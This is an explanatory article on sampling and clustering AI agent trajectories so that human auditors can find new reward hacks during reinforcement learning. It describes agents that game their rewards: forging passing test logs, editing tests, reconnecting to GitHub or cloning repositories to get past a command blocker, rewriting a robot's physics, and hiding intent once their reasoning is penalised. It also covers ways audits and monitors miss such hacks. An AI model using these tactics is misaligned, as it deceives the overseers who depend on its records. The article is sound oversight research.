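# Diversity and novelty sampling: choosing unfamiliar agent trajectories for human audit

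## What counts as new behaviour, and why random reading misses it

Diversity sampling and novelty sampling are methods for choosing which records of an AI agent's work a person should read when there are too many to read them all. Auditors can use them while an agent is still in training to look for behaviour nobody has examined yet. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps, issuing a command, receiving the result and deciding what to do next. *HACKTRACE* (2026), a paper on monitoring coding agents, describes them as writing code, running tests and revising their solutions after seeing the test results. A trajectory is the full record of one run: the task, the agent's reasoning where it is visible, its actions and the environment's responses.

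### Training, reward and the audit

Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the well-rewarded ones more likely. In GRPO, the algorithm used in several of the experiments below, the agent attempts each task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. One round of attempts and adjustment is a training step. A checkpoint is a copy of the agent saved at one point in training, from which developers can collect trajectories.

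For some tasks the grader is a fixed rule, such as a set of tests that the code must pass. Where no rule can settle whether the work is good, developers often use a second language model as the judge, which scores each attempt against a written rubric or a reference answer. The judge has tastes of its own. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write its score as a sum:

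J = r_true + B + ε

Here r_true is the quality that the developers want, B is what the judge's biases add (for length or self-praise, for example), and ε is noise. Training pushes up J as a whole. On this account, reward hacking occurs when the average of B rises while the average of r_true stays level or falls. More generally, it means obtaining high reward by exploiting a flaw in how reward is given, without doing the intended task. Nobody can observe r_true directly, so a rising reward curve looks the same whether r_true or B is rising, and somebody has to read what the agent did to tell which.

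Automated checks help with the hacks that people already know. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 kinds in coding alone, including edited tests, hard-coded answers and manipulated timeouts. But in *SearchArt*, a report on training search agents, Huawei Cloud's Post-Training Team (2026) judged it impractical to list every hack in fixed rules, because the agent's behaviour changes during training and differs between configurations. Their automated auditor uses written criteria, and the team adds new hacks to these after each experiment. Someone has to find a new hack before it can be added, which is the purpose of the human audit. Auditors read trajectories and record a verdict on each, building up a reviewed set.

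The running example is an invented coding agent whose only source of reward in training is a language-model judge. At each checkpoint, the developers collect a batch of 20,000 trajectories, and the auditors have time to read 200. In 20 trajectories of one batch, a prevalence of 0.1%, the agent uses a strategy that no auditor has seen. It skips the tests and forges a log in which every test passes, and the judge gives it full marks based on that log. A strategy here is a recurring way of obtaining reward, defined by what the agent does rather than by its task, so forging a log is the same strategy whether the agent was building a web server or a tax calculator.

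### What 200 random reads can find

Suppose the auditors draw their 200 trajectories at random. A single draw misses a strategy of prevalence p with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

In the invented example of the forged log, this probability is 18%, so more than four times out of five the auditors finish reading with no reason to suspect anything.

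| Prevalence | Trajectories among 20,000 | Chance that 200 reads include one | Reads needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | over 99.9% | about 60 |
| 1% | 200 | 87% | about 300 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 63% | about 600 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 18% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 2% | about 30,000 |

The last column is close to 3/p because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The formula assumes the same trajectory can be drawn more than once, but auditors who never repeat a read would still need to read about 2,780 of the 20,000 to be 95% sure of finding the forged log.

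Random reading will eventually find a strategy that earns high reward, because such a strategy spreads. If the forged log in the invented example doubled in prevalence at every checkpoint, 200 random reads per checkpoint would find it with 95% probability by the fourth, when it made up 0.8% of the batch. This delay matters more the faster hacks grow. In experiments where Wang and colleagues planted a known bias in the judge, the incidence of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset of hacking in all but one of the runs that hacked. A team that saves a checkpoint every few hundred steps could see a strategy go from negligible to dominant between two audits.

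A behaviour can also be much rarer than 0.1% at the start. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, sampled a small language model on mathematics problems before any reinforcement learning and looked for 14 families of answer known to fool judges, such as a lone "{" or the bare words "Thought process:". They found 19 instances across all 14 families in 174,760 responses. At that rate, 200 random reads would have about a 2% chance of including even one, and a 95% chance would take more than 27,000 reads.

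All this assumes that an auditor who reads a hack will recognise it. If the auditor does so only with probability r, the effective prevalence is rp, and at r = 0.5 the 18% falls to about 10%. Recognition seems to depend partly on which other trajectories the auditor reads alongside the hack. When Deshpande and colleagues gave language models coding trajectories one at a time, the best model's detection score (macro F1, which counts false alarms as well as misses) was 45%. When they gave it groups to compare, the score was 63%. These models were reading synthetic trajectories, and human auditors may do better, but the results are a reason to consider which trajectories an auditor reads together as well as how many.

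A stricter rule for what an audit can promise comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested models before release by having them continue real conversations from an earlier model's deployment. They split the problem of coverage in two: generating enough samples, and having an audit sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in them. For the audit they assumed that it would catch any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. They then allowed for up to ten new types and a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each type. The rarest detectable behaviour is then the smallest prevalence p for which

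Pr[Binomial(N, p) < 10] ≤ 0.005

With about 700,000 samples, p is 0.00286%, which gives about 20 expected appearances. In the invented example, the same rule would require the auditors to read all 20,000 trajectories. An automated audit can do that, provided it can recognise the behaviour, but 200 human reads would cover only 1% of them.

### Three meanings of "new"

If random reading covers too little, the obvious remedy is to read the trajectories that are new. "New" has at least three meanings here, and a sampler built for one can miss trajectories that are new in the other senses.

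A trajectory unlike anything in the reviewed set is new to the auditors, but it may not be new to the agent. The invented agent, for example, might have forged test logs at a constant rate of 0.1% since the first training step, without any auditor happening to draw one. Comparing this checkpoint with earlier ones would not reveal the forgery, because its rate has not changed. It is still worth finding, because it could become more common if the judge rewards it. Lyu and colleagues defined a pattern's exposure as how often the model produced it before training, multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. In all 12 of their main runs in which the model came to exploit the judge, the pattern with the highest exposure was the first to increase sharply. To get this result, they had to make the patterns more frequent by seeding them into the model's earlier fine-tuning. Their unseeded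 control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps, so many rare flaws probably stay rare, at least in short runs of small models.

A trajectory may instead be unlike what earlier checkpoints produced. Suppose forged logs were absent a month ago and now fill half the batch. Random reading would find them easily, since 200 reads would include about a hundred. But a sampler that looks for rarity would rank them among the most ordinary trajectories in the batch. A sampler that looks for distance from the reviewed set would also pass over them if an auditor had once read a forged log and filed it as a harmless oddity, because every later copy would count as familiar. The important change is their growth, which only a comparison over time shows. One pattern can replace another quickly. Lyu and colleagues seeded runs with two patterns, and in four runs the initially more frequent one won. In three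 of those four, the other pattern took off 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the winner by step 300.

A trajectory may also be rare only within the current batch. For example, the machine may run out of memory during a run, leaving a page of garbled error messages as the rest of the record. Few other trajectories in the batch resemble it, so a sampler that favours isolated trajectories will rank it near the top. But every checkpoint since the first has produced a few such crashes, and the auditors have already read dozens of them. Reading another takes as long as reading a forged log, and they learn nothing from it.

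Distance from the reviewed set is the definition of new behaviour that best fits an audit meant to find strategies nobody has looked at. The audit also needs to consider change over time, for the reason just given. Rarity is at best a substitute for either, convenient because it requires no past records. Distance from the reviewed set still needs careful interpretation, since a trajectory can differ from everything reviewed merely because the task is unfamiliar.

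### Strategies that appeared during training

Published accounts of training support the worry that new strategies appear after developers have dealt with the known ones. Deshpande and colleagues count work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) among several studies showing that rewards based on unit tests are open to hacking when developers do not guard them well. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a case in which developers did guard against a known leak. The coding model's training tasks came from real software projects, whose version history may contain the fix that the agent is supposed to write, so the developers removed the links, branches and tags that led to it. In later stages of reinforcement learning, the agent found other ways to reach the fix, by reconnecting the local project to GitHub or downloading the history again with commands such as git clone and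 curl. Agents need network access to install packages and read documentation, so instead of cutting it off, the developers blocked any command that combined a repository link with a network-access keyword.

In describing this blocker, the report cites manual reading of trajectories as evidence that the hacking had effectively stopped, but it does not explain how the team first noticed the new commands. The strength of that evidence depends on how many trajectories the team read, by the same formula as before. Six hundred clean trajectories would make a remaining prevalence of 0.5% unlikely, but 0.1% would still be quite possible. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a system for reinforcement learning of agents, reports much the same behaviour in a training run. The agents searched the Git history for the correct version or downloaded the original source code, and the developers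 responded by disabling Git commands and hiding the history.

Sometimes people outside the training team are the first to notice a new behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins that spread through several generations of its models. Users gave the first warning, before any evaluation or training metric, when they complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in tone. When OpenAI looked into the model's verbal tics, a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the words to be included. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch. It later compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs on the same tasks that did not, and found that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality favoured the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.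 GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause. The habit was a verbal tic rather than a strategy, and each mention looked harmless, so an auditor could have read several such answers and passed them all.

GPT-5.1 also introduced a more serious new behaviour, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They report that their automated audit would have caught this before release, but they established that only in retrospect, and they regard one fairly common behaviour as limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. Although they call the behaviour fairly common, it occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 replies when GPT-5.4 was in use, so 200 replies read at random would have a 7% chance of including at least one instance.

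None of these accounts gives the training step at which the hack began. Wang and colleagues measured the onset of hacking in experiments with planted biases. They scored every output with two judges, one clean and one that added a bonus for a chosen feature such as self-praise. They dated the onset to the first step at which the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring outputs showing the feature both passed set thresholds. Hacking appeared in six of eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner where the feature had correlated with good work in the first 60 steps, presumably because training then reinforced the two together. An ordinary training run has no clean judge for comparison, so auditors cannot time an audit to the onset. They have to repeat the audit and learn as much as possible from the few trajectories they can read each time.

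### Ways of choosing what to read

Auditors who read 200 trajectories have a 95% chance of seeing a strategy at least once if it appears in 1.5% of what they read. In the invented example, a sampler would therefore have to select forged logs about fifteen times as often as random sampling does, so that the 200 trajectories include, on average, three of the 20 forged logs.

Random selection does not enrich the sample, but it gives every trajectory the same chance of being chosen, so auditors can estimate prevalence directly from what they find. Reward-targeted selection takes the trajectories with the highest reward, because a successful hack by definition gets a high reward. Disagreement-targeted selection takes those on which judges or reward models give different verdicts. Diversity sampling chooses a batch of trajectories that differ from one another, so that one common behaviour does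 not fill the batch. Novelty scoring ranks each trajectory by its distance from a reference set, usually the reviewed set. Group comparison finds kinds of behaviour that are more common in one set of runs, such as those from the latest checkpoint, than in the others.

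## Turning trajectories into points that can be compared

Diversity sampling, novelty scoring and group comparison all need a measure of how alike two trajectories are. The usual approach is to turn text into an embedding, a list of numbers (often a few thousand) that a separate model, the encoder, computes so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. Each list is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. The most common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists u and v drawn as arrows from the origin:

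cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Two trajectories can be alike because the agent used the same web framework, wrote in the same programming language, or cheated in the same way. A general-purpose encoder mixes these kinds of similarity together. In the invented example, the auditors want a forged log from a web-server project to lie near a forged log from a tax calculator, and far from an honest run on the same web server. Where the points lie depends mostly on the text the auditors give the encoder, and later steps can't recover a difference that the points don't capture.

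### Actions, segments and whole trajectories

Auditors read trajectories, so the obvious choice is to represent each one as a single point, but agent runs can be too long to embed in one pass. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) describes runs of 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the encoder used in that study accepts 8,192 tokens at a time. Embedding only the opening would miss most hacks. In *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward hacking in agent benchmarks, human annotators located 419 exploits in 314 trajectories. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, after a stretch of legitimate work.

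Averaging uses the whole run, but it can bury a single decisive step. Suppose a trajectory has T steps, each with an embedding e_t of length 1, and the trajectory's point is their mean:

m = (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_T) / T

Replacing one honest step with a forged one moves the average m by at most 2/T, because two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2. In a run of 50 steps, the most it can move is 0.04. Changing the project alters nearly every step, so the averages will mostly reflect the project.

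Averaging preserves information that is spread over many steps. Gill and colleagues averaged the embeddings of every action and every response from the environment, then trained a simple classifier for each task to tell successful runs from failed ones. The AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random success above a random failure, ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 across nine combinations of model and benchmark. This problem is easier than the audit's because each classifier had about 33 labelled runs of the same task to learn from, and because success or failure tends to affect much of a run.

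Embedding each action separately avoids the dilution. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), a tool for finding unknown misbehaviour, treats each tool call as a unit, and *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a system for monitoring agents in production, embeds every step. The decisive action then has its own point, but it makes up a smaller share of the data. If each trajectory in the invented example has 50 actions and each forgery takes one, the 20 forged logs are 20 points among a million, or 0.002% of actions. A sampler that ranks trajectories by their most unusual action will also favour long ones, because they have more chances to contain something odd.

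Some strategies can't be recognised from any single action. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one command from a coding run in which the agent was looking up the official fix in the project's version history. Claude labelled the command a routine investigation step, and recognised the problem only after reading a description of the exploit. Many hacks also have several parts. Zheng and colleagues found 110 exploits that began and ended with different weaknesses. Of these, 106 combined weaknesses of different classes, such as control over a trusted file followed by a forged reward.

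Segments are a compromise between single actions and whole trajectories. The simplest segment is an action together with the environment's response, which shows whether the action worked. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu et al., 2026) uses windows of 1,024 tokens that overlap by half. These windows can hold several related actions, but because they are cut by length, a boundary can fall in the middle of an exploit, and two halves of an exploit that are far apart never share a window. For an audit, it makes sense to search over actions or short segments and then read the whole trajectory around each result.

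### Summarising by intent

Raw actions are full of file paths, library names and code that have nothing to do with strategy. Zhong and colleagues therefore have a language model rewrite each action before embedding it. The model receives the action and the environment's response, and writes two lines of about ten words each: what the agent did, and the likely reason. It must leave out the names of projects, files and functions, and it must not repeat the content of successful output. One of the examples in their prompt is a command that prints 21 lines from a file in Django, a web framework:

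| | Text |
|---|---|
| Raw action | `sed -n '360,380p' django/apps/registry.py` |
| Good summary | Read a range of lines from a source file / For inspecting surrounding logic |
| Bad summary | Displayed registry code around cache clearing / For understanding how readiness flags reset |

The bad summary is accurate, and a person might find it the more informative of the two. But its vocabulary would place it near other texts about registries and caches, when it should be near other summaries of reading code. The model must also report when an action fails. If the agent tries to move a file that does not exist and the summary leaves out the failure, the trajectory would be mapped to the same point as one where the move succeeded.

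Summarising reduced the reading needed to find a first confirmed problem on all three of Zhong and colleagues' test sets. It takes one model call per action, and they paid about $35 to process 11,855 actions. At that rate, the hypothetical batch of a million would cost about $3,000 per checkpoint.

Abstraction can remove too much. Suppose an agent writes "142 passed" into a results file without having run any tests. A model that receives only this action might summarise it as "Wrote test results to a log file / For recording the outcome", which would equally describe a script that logs real results. For the summary to show that no tests ran, the model also needs a list of the agent's earlier commands, which makes every call longer and more expensive.

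Summaries of whole runs have the opposite problem, because a single sentence about 50 steps can omit the most important step. *GenMem* (2026), a memory system for agents, guards against this with a prompt that requires a numbered list of steps and a separate field for the steps that most affected the final answer. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) compresses each coding run into four fields: the task's goal, the context explored, the edits made and an overview of the path. An auditor using this format would want to drop the goal before embedding, because it restores the task information that the summary is supposed to remove.

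### Testing the summaries on known pairs

Zhong and colleagues calibrated their prompt on 19 hand-picked actions, each with the environment's response. Some did the same thing in different projects, such as reading lines from a Django file and from a file in SymPy, a mathematics library. Others did the same thing with different tools, and still others were plainly different, such as running tests and backing up a file. They embedded the summaries, calculated the cosine similarity of every pair, and revised the prompt until similarity was high within each kind of action and low between kinds. They learned to suppress rare nouns, because one unusual word copied from the output could create a spurious cluster.

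All 19 were ordinary actions, and none involved reward hacking. This kept the later tests fair, but it means the calibration shows only that familiar acts group together, not whether a hack would stand apart from them. Auditors can extend the test with hacks they already know. For each hack, they choose a match (the same hack in another project) and a decoy (an honest action from the same project), then count how often the match is closer to the original hack than the decoy is. If the decoy is usually closer, the points describe the project rather than the action, and the auditors should revise the summaries before using any sampler.

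### Features other than text embeddings

The features that take the least compute come straight from the log. Counting tool calls requires no model, and it can show that an action is missing, which the embedding of a single action cannot. In the invented example, the counts alone are enough to make a run suspicious if it has a passing test log but no test command. Dar argues that much of what agents write is regular enough for plain text searches, because tool names, argument formats and error messages recur. These searches take almost no compute, but they cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to describe, whereas embeddings give every step a position.

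The order of actions can also be a feature. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) treats trajectories as event logs and reconstructs the usual flow from one recurring action to the next. It then compares texts only within one type of action, such as final answers with other final answers. In its worked example, 95 of 98 answers formed two clusters and the paper set aside the other three as negligible, although an audit for new strategies would start with them. So far, order has added little to the prediction of success. Gill and colleagues reduced each run to a sequence of states and gave a classifier either the states alone or the states with adjacent pairs. Adding the pairs raised AUROC from 0.913 to 0.948 in one of nine settings, and in the rest it made little difference or slightly lowered the score. Order may still matter more for hacks, because whether a log file is honest or forged can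 depend on whether a test run came before it.

Lists of edited files are equally easy to collect and are sometimes enough to identify a hack. On ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose coding tasks have no honest solution, Zhong and colleagues could count any edit to a test file as a hack, and a simple rule on file paths found 297 among 26,375 actions. But a hack can also be in a file that the agent is supposed to write. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent whose task was to program the movements of a two-legged robot. Its list of edited files looked normal because it submitted only the file the task called for, but that file contained a function that rewrote the robot's physical model to make it almost weightless, so that nearly any movement would pass.

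The agent's reasoning text is an attractive addition, because a model sometimes states its plan openly. The one direct comparison among these studies found no benefit. Gill and colleagues tested it on customer-service tasks, with the only one of their three models that exposes its reasoning:

| What they embedded | AUROC from averaged embeddings | AUROC from clustered steps |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and responses | 0.910 | 0.916 |
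| Reasoning only | 0.886 | 0.790 |
| All three | 0.906 | 0.852 |

Reasoning predicted success fairly well, but it added nothing to what the actions already showed, and it made the clusters worse. These results come from one model on one benchmark and concern only the prediction of success, so they do not settle whether reasoning helps to find hacks. Zhong and colleagues also cite Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, who found that penalising bad thoughts in the reasoning during training can leave the intention in place but unstated. An audit that relied on the reasoning would then stop detecting the strategy as it became established.

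Internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, might show what the written record leaves out. Gill and colleagues mention work by Sun and colleagues (2026) that recovered signs of correctness from a model's activations at successive reasoning steps. Activations have a serious drawback for auditing across checkpoints, because training changes the model that produces them, so the same behaviour can have different coordinates a week later. They also require access to the model's weights, as do the gradient fingerprints described in the next section.

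Sparse autoencoders avoid part of this problem. They are networks that rewrite another model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, in which each entry tends to match one recognisable concept. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, pass each text through a fixed "reader" model, so they can use text from any agent without needing its weights. For each concept they keep the highest value anywhere in the text, which preserves a single strong occurrence that averaging would dilute. Because the concepts have labels, an analyst can discard those about subject matter and compare texts on tone or reasoning style alone.

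In one test, Jiang and colleagues mixed 10 texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian full of emojis, into 990 ordinary ones. Their method recovered the combinations, while a language model given the same collection found them in only some shufflings. Their method also compared collections of texts at between an eighth and a half of the cost of using a language model. But the autoencoder accepted only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a long trajectory would need splitting. About 4,000 of its 65,536 features had no label, possibly because the company that built it had removed many of the harmful ones, which auditors would particularly want.

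Yan and colleagues applied the same idea to reinforcement learning. They trained a large model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and looked for features that became more or less common during training. To test each finding, they gave language-model judges two 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and checked whether a description of the finding helped the judges put them in order. It helped for 90% of the findings built from groups of related features, 45% of those from single features and 21% of those from language-model summaries. The short excerpts probably put the summaries at a disadvantage, because they tended to describe plans that unfold over many turns. The researchers report that the features led them to a surprising reward hack. In their studies with people, though, many features that looked interesting either didn't help participants with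 a practical task or hindered them.

Ordinary dense embeddings have a related weakness when a team uses them to check coverage. *Less is Enough* (2026), a paper on creating training data, shows that a cluster can count as covered even though a particular feature inside it is missing. Its proof defines coverage by sparse-autoencoder features, so dense clusters could at best match those features in the comparison. The warning still applies to audits, because a forged log that falls into a large cluster of log-writing actions will look familiar once someone has read a few genuine logs.

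### How distances mislead

The most common failure is that the points group by task instead of by the agent's behaviour. Long blocks of code are one cause, and Dar lists them among the limits of clustering agent steps. The problem is easy to measure by counting how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours come from the same project. In a batch spread evenly over 100 projects, chance would give about 1%, so a figure of 60% would mean that the distances mainly reflect projects. The same check works for programming language and for length. Length needs particular care when a feature is a total or records only whether something occurred, because longer runs score higher on both. Some of this variation is worth keeping. One of the changes that Yan and colleagues confirmed in their Diplomacy run was a tendency to switch languages in mid-conversation, which a summary that always left out the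 language would have missed.

A subtler failure occurs when an agent's explanation misleads the summariser. In one of the hacks that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent added special tracking code to a library, with a comment that the result matched "historical tests", though no such tests existed. A summariser that relied on the comment would write something like "For preserving compatibility", and the hack would be grouped with routine maintenance. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* restricts its summariser to observable actions and edits, with no guesses about correctness or unstated reasoning. This is safer, but it loses the line about motive, which helps separate acts with different purposes. A team can keep both the safety and the motive line by embedding that line separately from the rest of the summary. It can also summarise a few hundred actions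 twice, once with the agent's comments and explanations removed, and read the ones whose points move furthest between the two versions. The agent's text may even contain instructions, so Zhong and colleagues end their prompt by telling the summariser to ignore them.

Changing the encoder makes comparisons over time invalid, because each encoder arranges its space differently. Software may not catch the mistake. Gemini Embedding 001, which Zhong and colleagues used by default, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large both produce lists of 3,072 numbers, so a program would calculate a distance between them without raising an error. If a team switched encoders between two checkpoints, the entire new batch could appear unfamiliar, and the forged logs would not stand out. When Zhong and colleagues reran their whole method with a weaker summariser and a different encoder, it found problems about as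 quickly. This suggests that the choice of encoder matters less than using the same one throughout.

All checkpoints need the same frozen encoder, summariser and prompt, because changing any of them moves every point. Teams should keep the raw text so that, if they have to change a component, they can reprocess everything, including the trajectories already reviewed. They can detect accidental changes by re-embedding a small fixed set of trajectories at each checkpoint and checking that the points have not moved. Training an encoder specially for the purpose is riskier. Gill and colleagues trained a model on top of their frozen embeddings to separate success from failure, and it did no better than an untrained version on benchmarks outside its training. The clusters built on a frozen encoder can still be updated. Dar warns that old clusters can give an outdated picture of behaviour that has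 drifted, because each new step is assigned to the nearest existing cluster.

### Evidence that the trajectory does not contain

However good a distance measure is, it can only compare what the trajectory records contain. Zheng and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect reward hacking from transcripts. They gave it 40 trajectories from 26 tasks, some with reward hacking and some without, along with the task description and the benchmark's own result, but no records from the machine that ran the agent or from the grader. Over three trials per trajectory, the model's per-trial accuracy was 36.4%. By majority vote, it missed 65% of the trajectories with reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of those without.

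They conclude that the trajectory alone carries too little signal. The figure is odd, because a model with no information would be right about half the time. Some of the shortfall may be chance, since there were only 40 trajectories, and some may come from honest runs that looked suspicious and hacks that looked clean. Transcripts can be more informative than this. When Zhong and colleagues gave whole trajectories from ImpossibleBench to language-model judges, the best judge reached an AUROC of 0.967. The typical hack there was an edit to a test, which was easy to see in the transcript.

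The system that Zheng and colleagues built used evidence from the infrastructure, such as which files reached the grader and where the reward came from. It gave no verdict in 12.5% of 144 cases and was right in 96% of the rest. The gap between 36% and 96% overstates what the extra evidence contributed, because the 144 cases were a different set of runs from the 40 and many were replays of known exploits or of reference solutions. Still, their annotators' experience also suggests that this evidence helps. In many of the failed attempts, the agent had tampered with something that the grader never used, and the annotators could establish this only because reward records and grader output had survived.

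Evidence of this kind has to be in the record before anyone summarises or embeds the record. In the invented example, the machine's process log would show that no test program ever started, and a copy of the judge's input would show that the forged log was among the documents it scored. With both facts attached, the summariser can write "Submitted a passing test log with no test run", and the 20 forgeries have a chance of being grouped together, apart from honest logs. Collecting such records is cheap compared with interpreting them. The rule-based part of Zheng and colleagues' system needs no model calls, whereas a full analysis with language models costs $5 to $10 per run, or $100,000 to $200,000 for a batch of 20,000.

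## Clustering trajectories and reading from every cluster

Once each trajectory is a point, auditors can group similar points into clusters and read a few trajectories from each. A common behaviour then takes up a handful of reads instead of most of them. In the invented example, this helps only if the 20 forged logs end up in a small cluster of their own. That depends on the clustering algorithm and on settings that someone must choose before anyone has seen the strategy. The example uses one point per trajectory to keep the arithmetic simple. A team that embeds single actions would have about a million points and would need far more clusters to isolate 20 of them.

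### K-means and the number of clusters

In k-means, the user chooses the number of clusters, k, in advance. The algorithm places k centres among the points, usually at random, and assigns every point to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the two steps until the assignments stop changing. This brings down the total squared distance

S = Σ ‖x − c(x)‖²

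where c(x) is the centre of the cluster that contains x. The method suits round clusters of similar spread. It leaves no point out, so an isolated trajectory joins the nearest cluster however far away that is.

Because S is a total over all points, a small group has to be very distinct to earn a centre. If a group of a points and a group of b points share one centre instead of having one each, S is higher by

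ab / (a + b) × D²

where D is the distance between the two groups' means. Suppose the 20 forged logs share a centre with 1,980 honest trajectories that also write test results to a file. Giving the forged logs their own centre would lower S by 19.8 D². Using the same centre to split some other cluster of 2,000 into equal halves, with means a distance d apart, would lower S by 500 d². The forged logs are the better use of the centre only if D is more than about five times d. Raising k helps, because the large clusters get smaller and there is less to gain from splitting them again, but the auditors then have more clusters to read.

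Anthropic took this limit into account in Clio, its system for studying how people use its Claude models (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model summarises each conversation in a sentence or two, an encoder embeds the summaries, and k-means sorts them into up to several thousand clusters. A second model names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues estimated the cost at $49 per 100,000 conversations. They published their prompts but not their values of k, because an abuser who knew k could work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice by not forming its own cluster.

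Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 conversations they had generated on known topics, and it placed 94% of them in the right one of 20 broad categories. With 18 categories of harmful content, the figure was 84%. The average category in the first test held 5% of the conversations, so the result applies to common topics. They say that Clio is not useful for rare patterns such as a single case of extreme misuse. Its successes in safety work involved large clusters. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the cluster led Anthropic to a coordinated network, which it removed.

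For general research, Clio also discards small clusters to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from such systems, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum size. An audit team that copied this rule would discard a cluster of 20 forged logs. Anthropic drops the minimum sizes when it uses Clio for safety.

### A measured case of a lost minority

In an experiment on reward hacking, k-means failed on a minority much larger than 0.1%. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, studied models that exploit a loophole while writing plausible reasoning. In their mathematics task, for instance, the correct answer was in the prompt, disguised as a problem ID. For each response they computed a gradient, the direction of change in the model's weights that would make that response more likely.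 They computed it for small adapters added to five of the model's layers, then compressed it to a list of 1,024 numbers, the fingerprint.

They then split the fingerprints in two by k-means. An "expert" examined the 16 responses nearest each centre, and the cluster with the higher share of honest responses became the honest one. The expert was a language model, GPT-5.3. Thirty-two reads therefore labelled the entire collection, and each response got a score based on its distances from the two centres. On logic puzzles and code, the F1 score was around 80%, against about 60% for the better of two competing detectors. On mathematics they also clustered ordinary text embeddings for comparison:

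| Training step | F1 with gradient fingerprints | F1 with text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

By step 20, about 92% of the responses were hacks. Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute the collapse to this imbalance, because k-means tends to split data more evenly. It failed to isolate the honest responses, which made up 8% of the data, 80 times the share of the forged logs in the invented example. The choice of k caused a milder failure on the logic puzzles. A third group of responses had appeared by step 25, but with k = 2 it was clustered with one of the other groups, and F1 fell from 83% to 77%.

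Fingerprints carry information that the text embeddings missed, but they take a lot of computing. At the reported average of 2.8 minutes per sample, a batch of 20,000 would take about 940 machine-hours, and agent trajectories are usually much longer than answers to math problems.

### Hierarchical clustering and HDBSCAN

Hierarchical clustering lets the user choose the number of clusters after the algorithm has run. In its usual form, every point starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. The merges form a tree, which the user cuts at a chosen distance or number of clusters.

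The result depends on how the distance between clusters is defined. Ward's method chooses the merge that adds least to S, so the formula above applies again and small groups are merged early. Average linkage uses the mean distance between the members of two clusters, whatever their sizes, so a tight group of 20 stays separate until the merging distance reaches its distance from the nearest cluster. Isolated points stay separate too, so cutting the tree into 40 clusters may produce one enormous cluster and 39 tiny ones. Cutting at a fixed distance avoids this, but the number of clusters then varies from batch to batch. The standard method also needs the distance between every pair of points, which is a manageable 200 million or so for 20,000 trajectories but 500 billion for a million actions.

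HDBSCAN defines a cluster as a dense region with sparser space around it. It starts by measuring how crowded each point's surroundings are. The core distance of a point, core(x), is the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour, where m is a small number such as 10. The algorithm then replaces the distance between two points with

d*(x, y) = max{core(x), core(y), d(x, y)}

which moves points in sparse regions away from everything else. It joins all the points into a network with the smallest possible total length, then removes the links one at a time, longest first, so that the network falls apart. The user sets a minimum cluster size. When a removal breaks off a piece smaller than this, the algorithm treats the piece as points dropping out. When both pieces are large enough, it records two new clusters. Finally, it keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of distances and labels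 the remaining points as noise.

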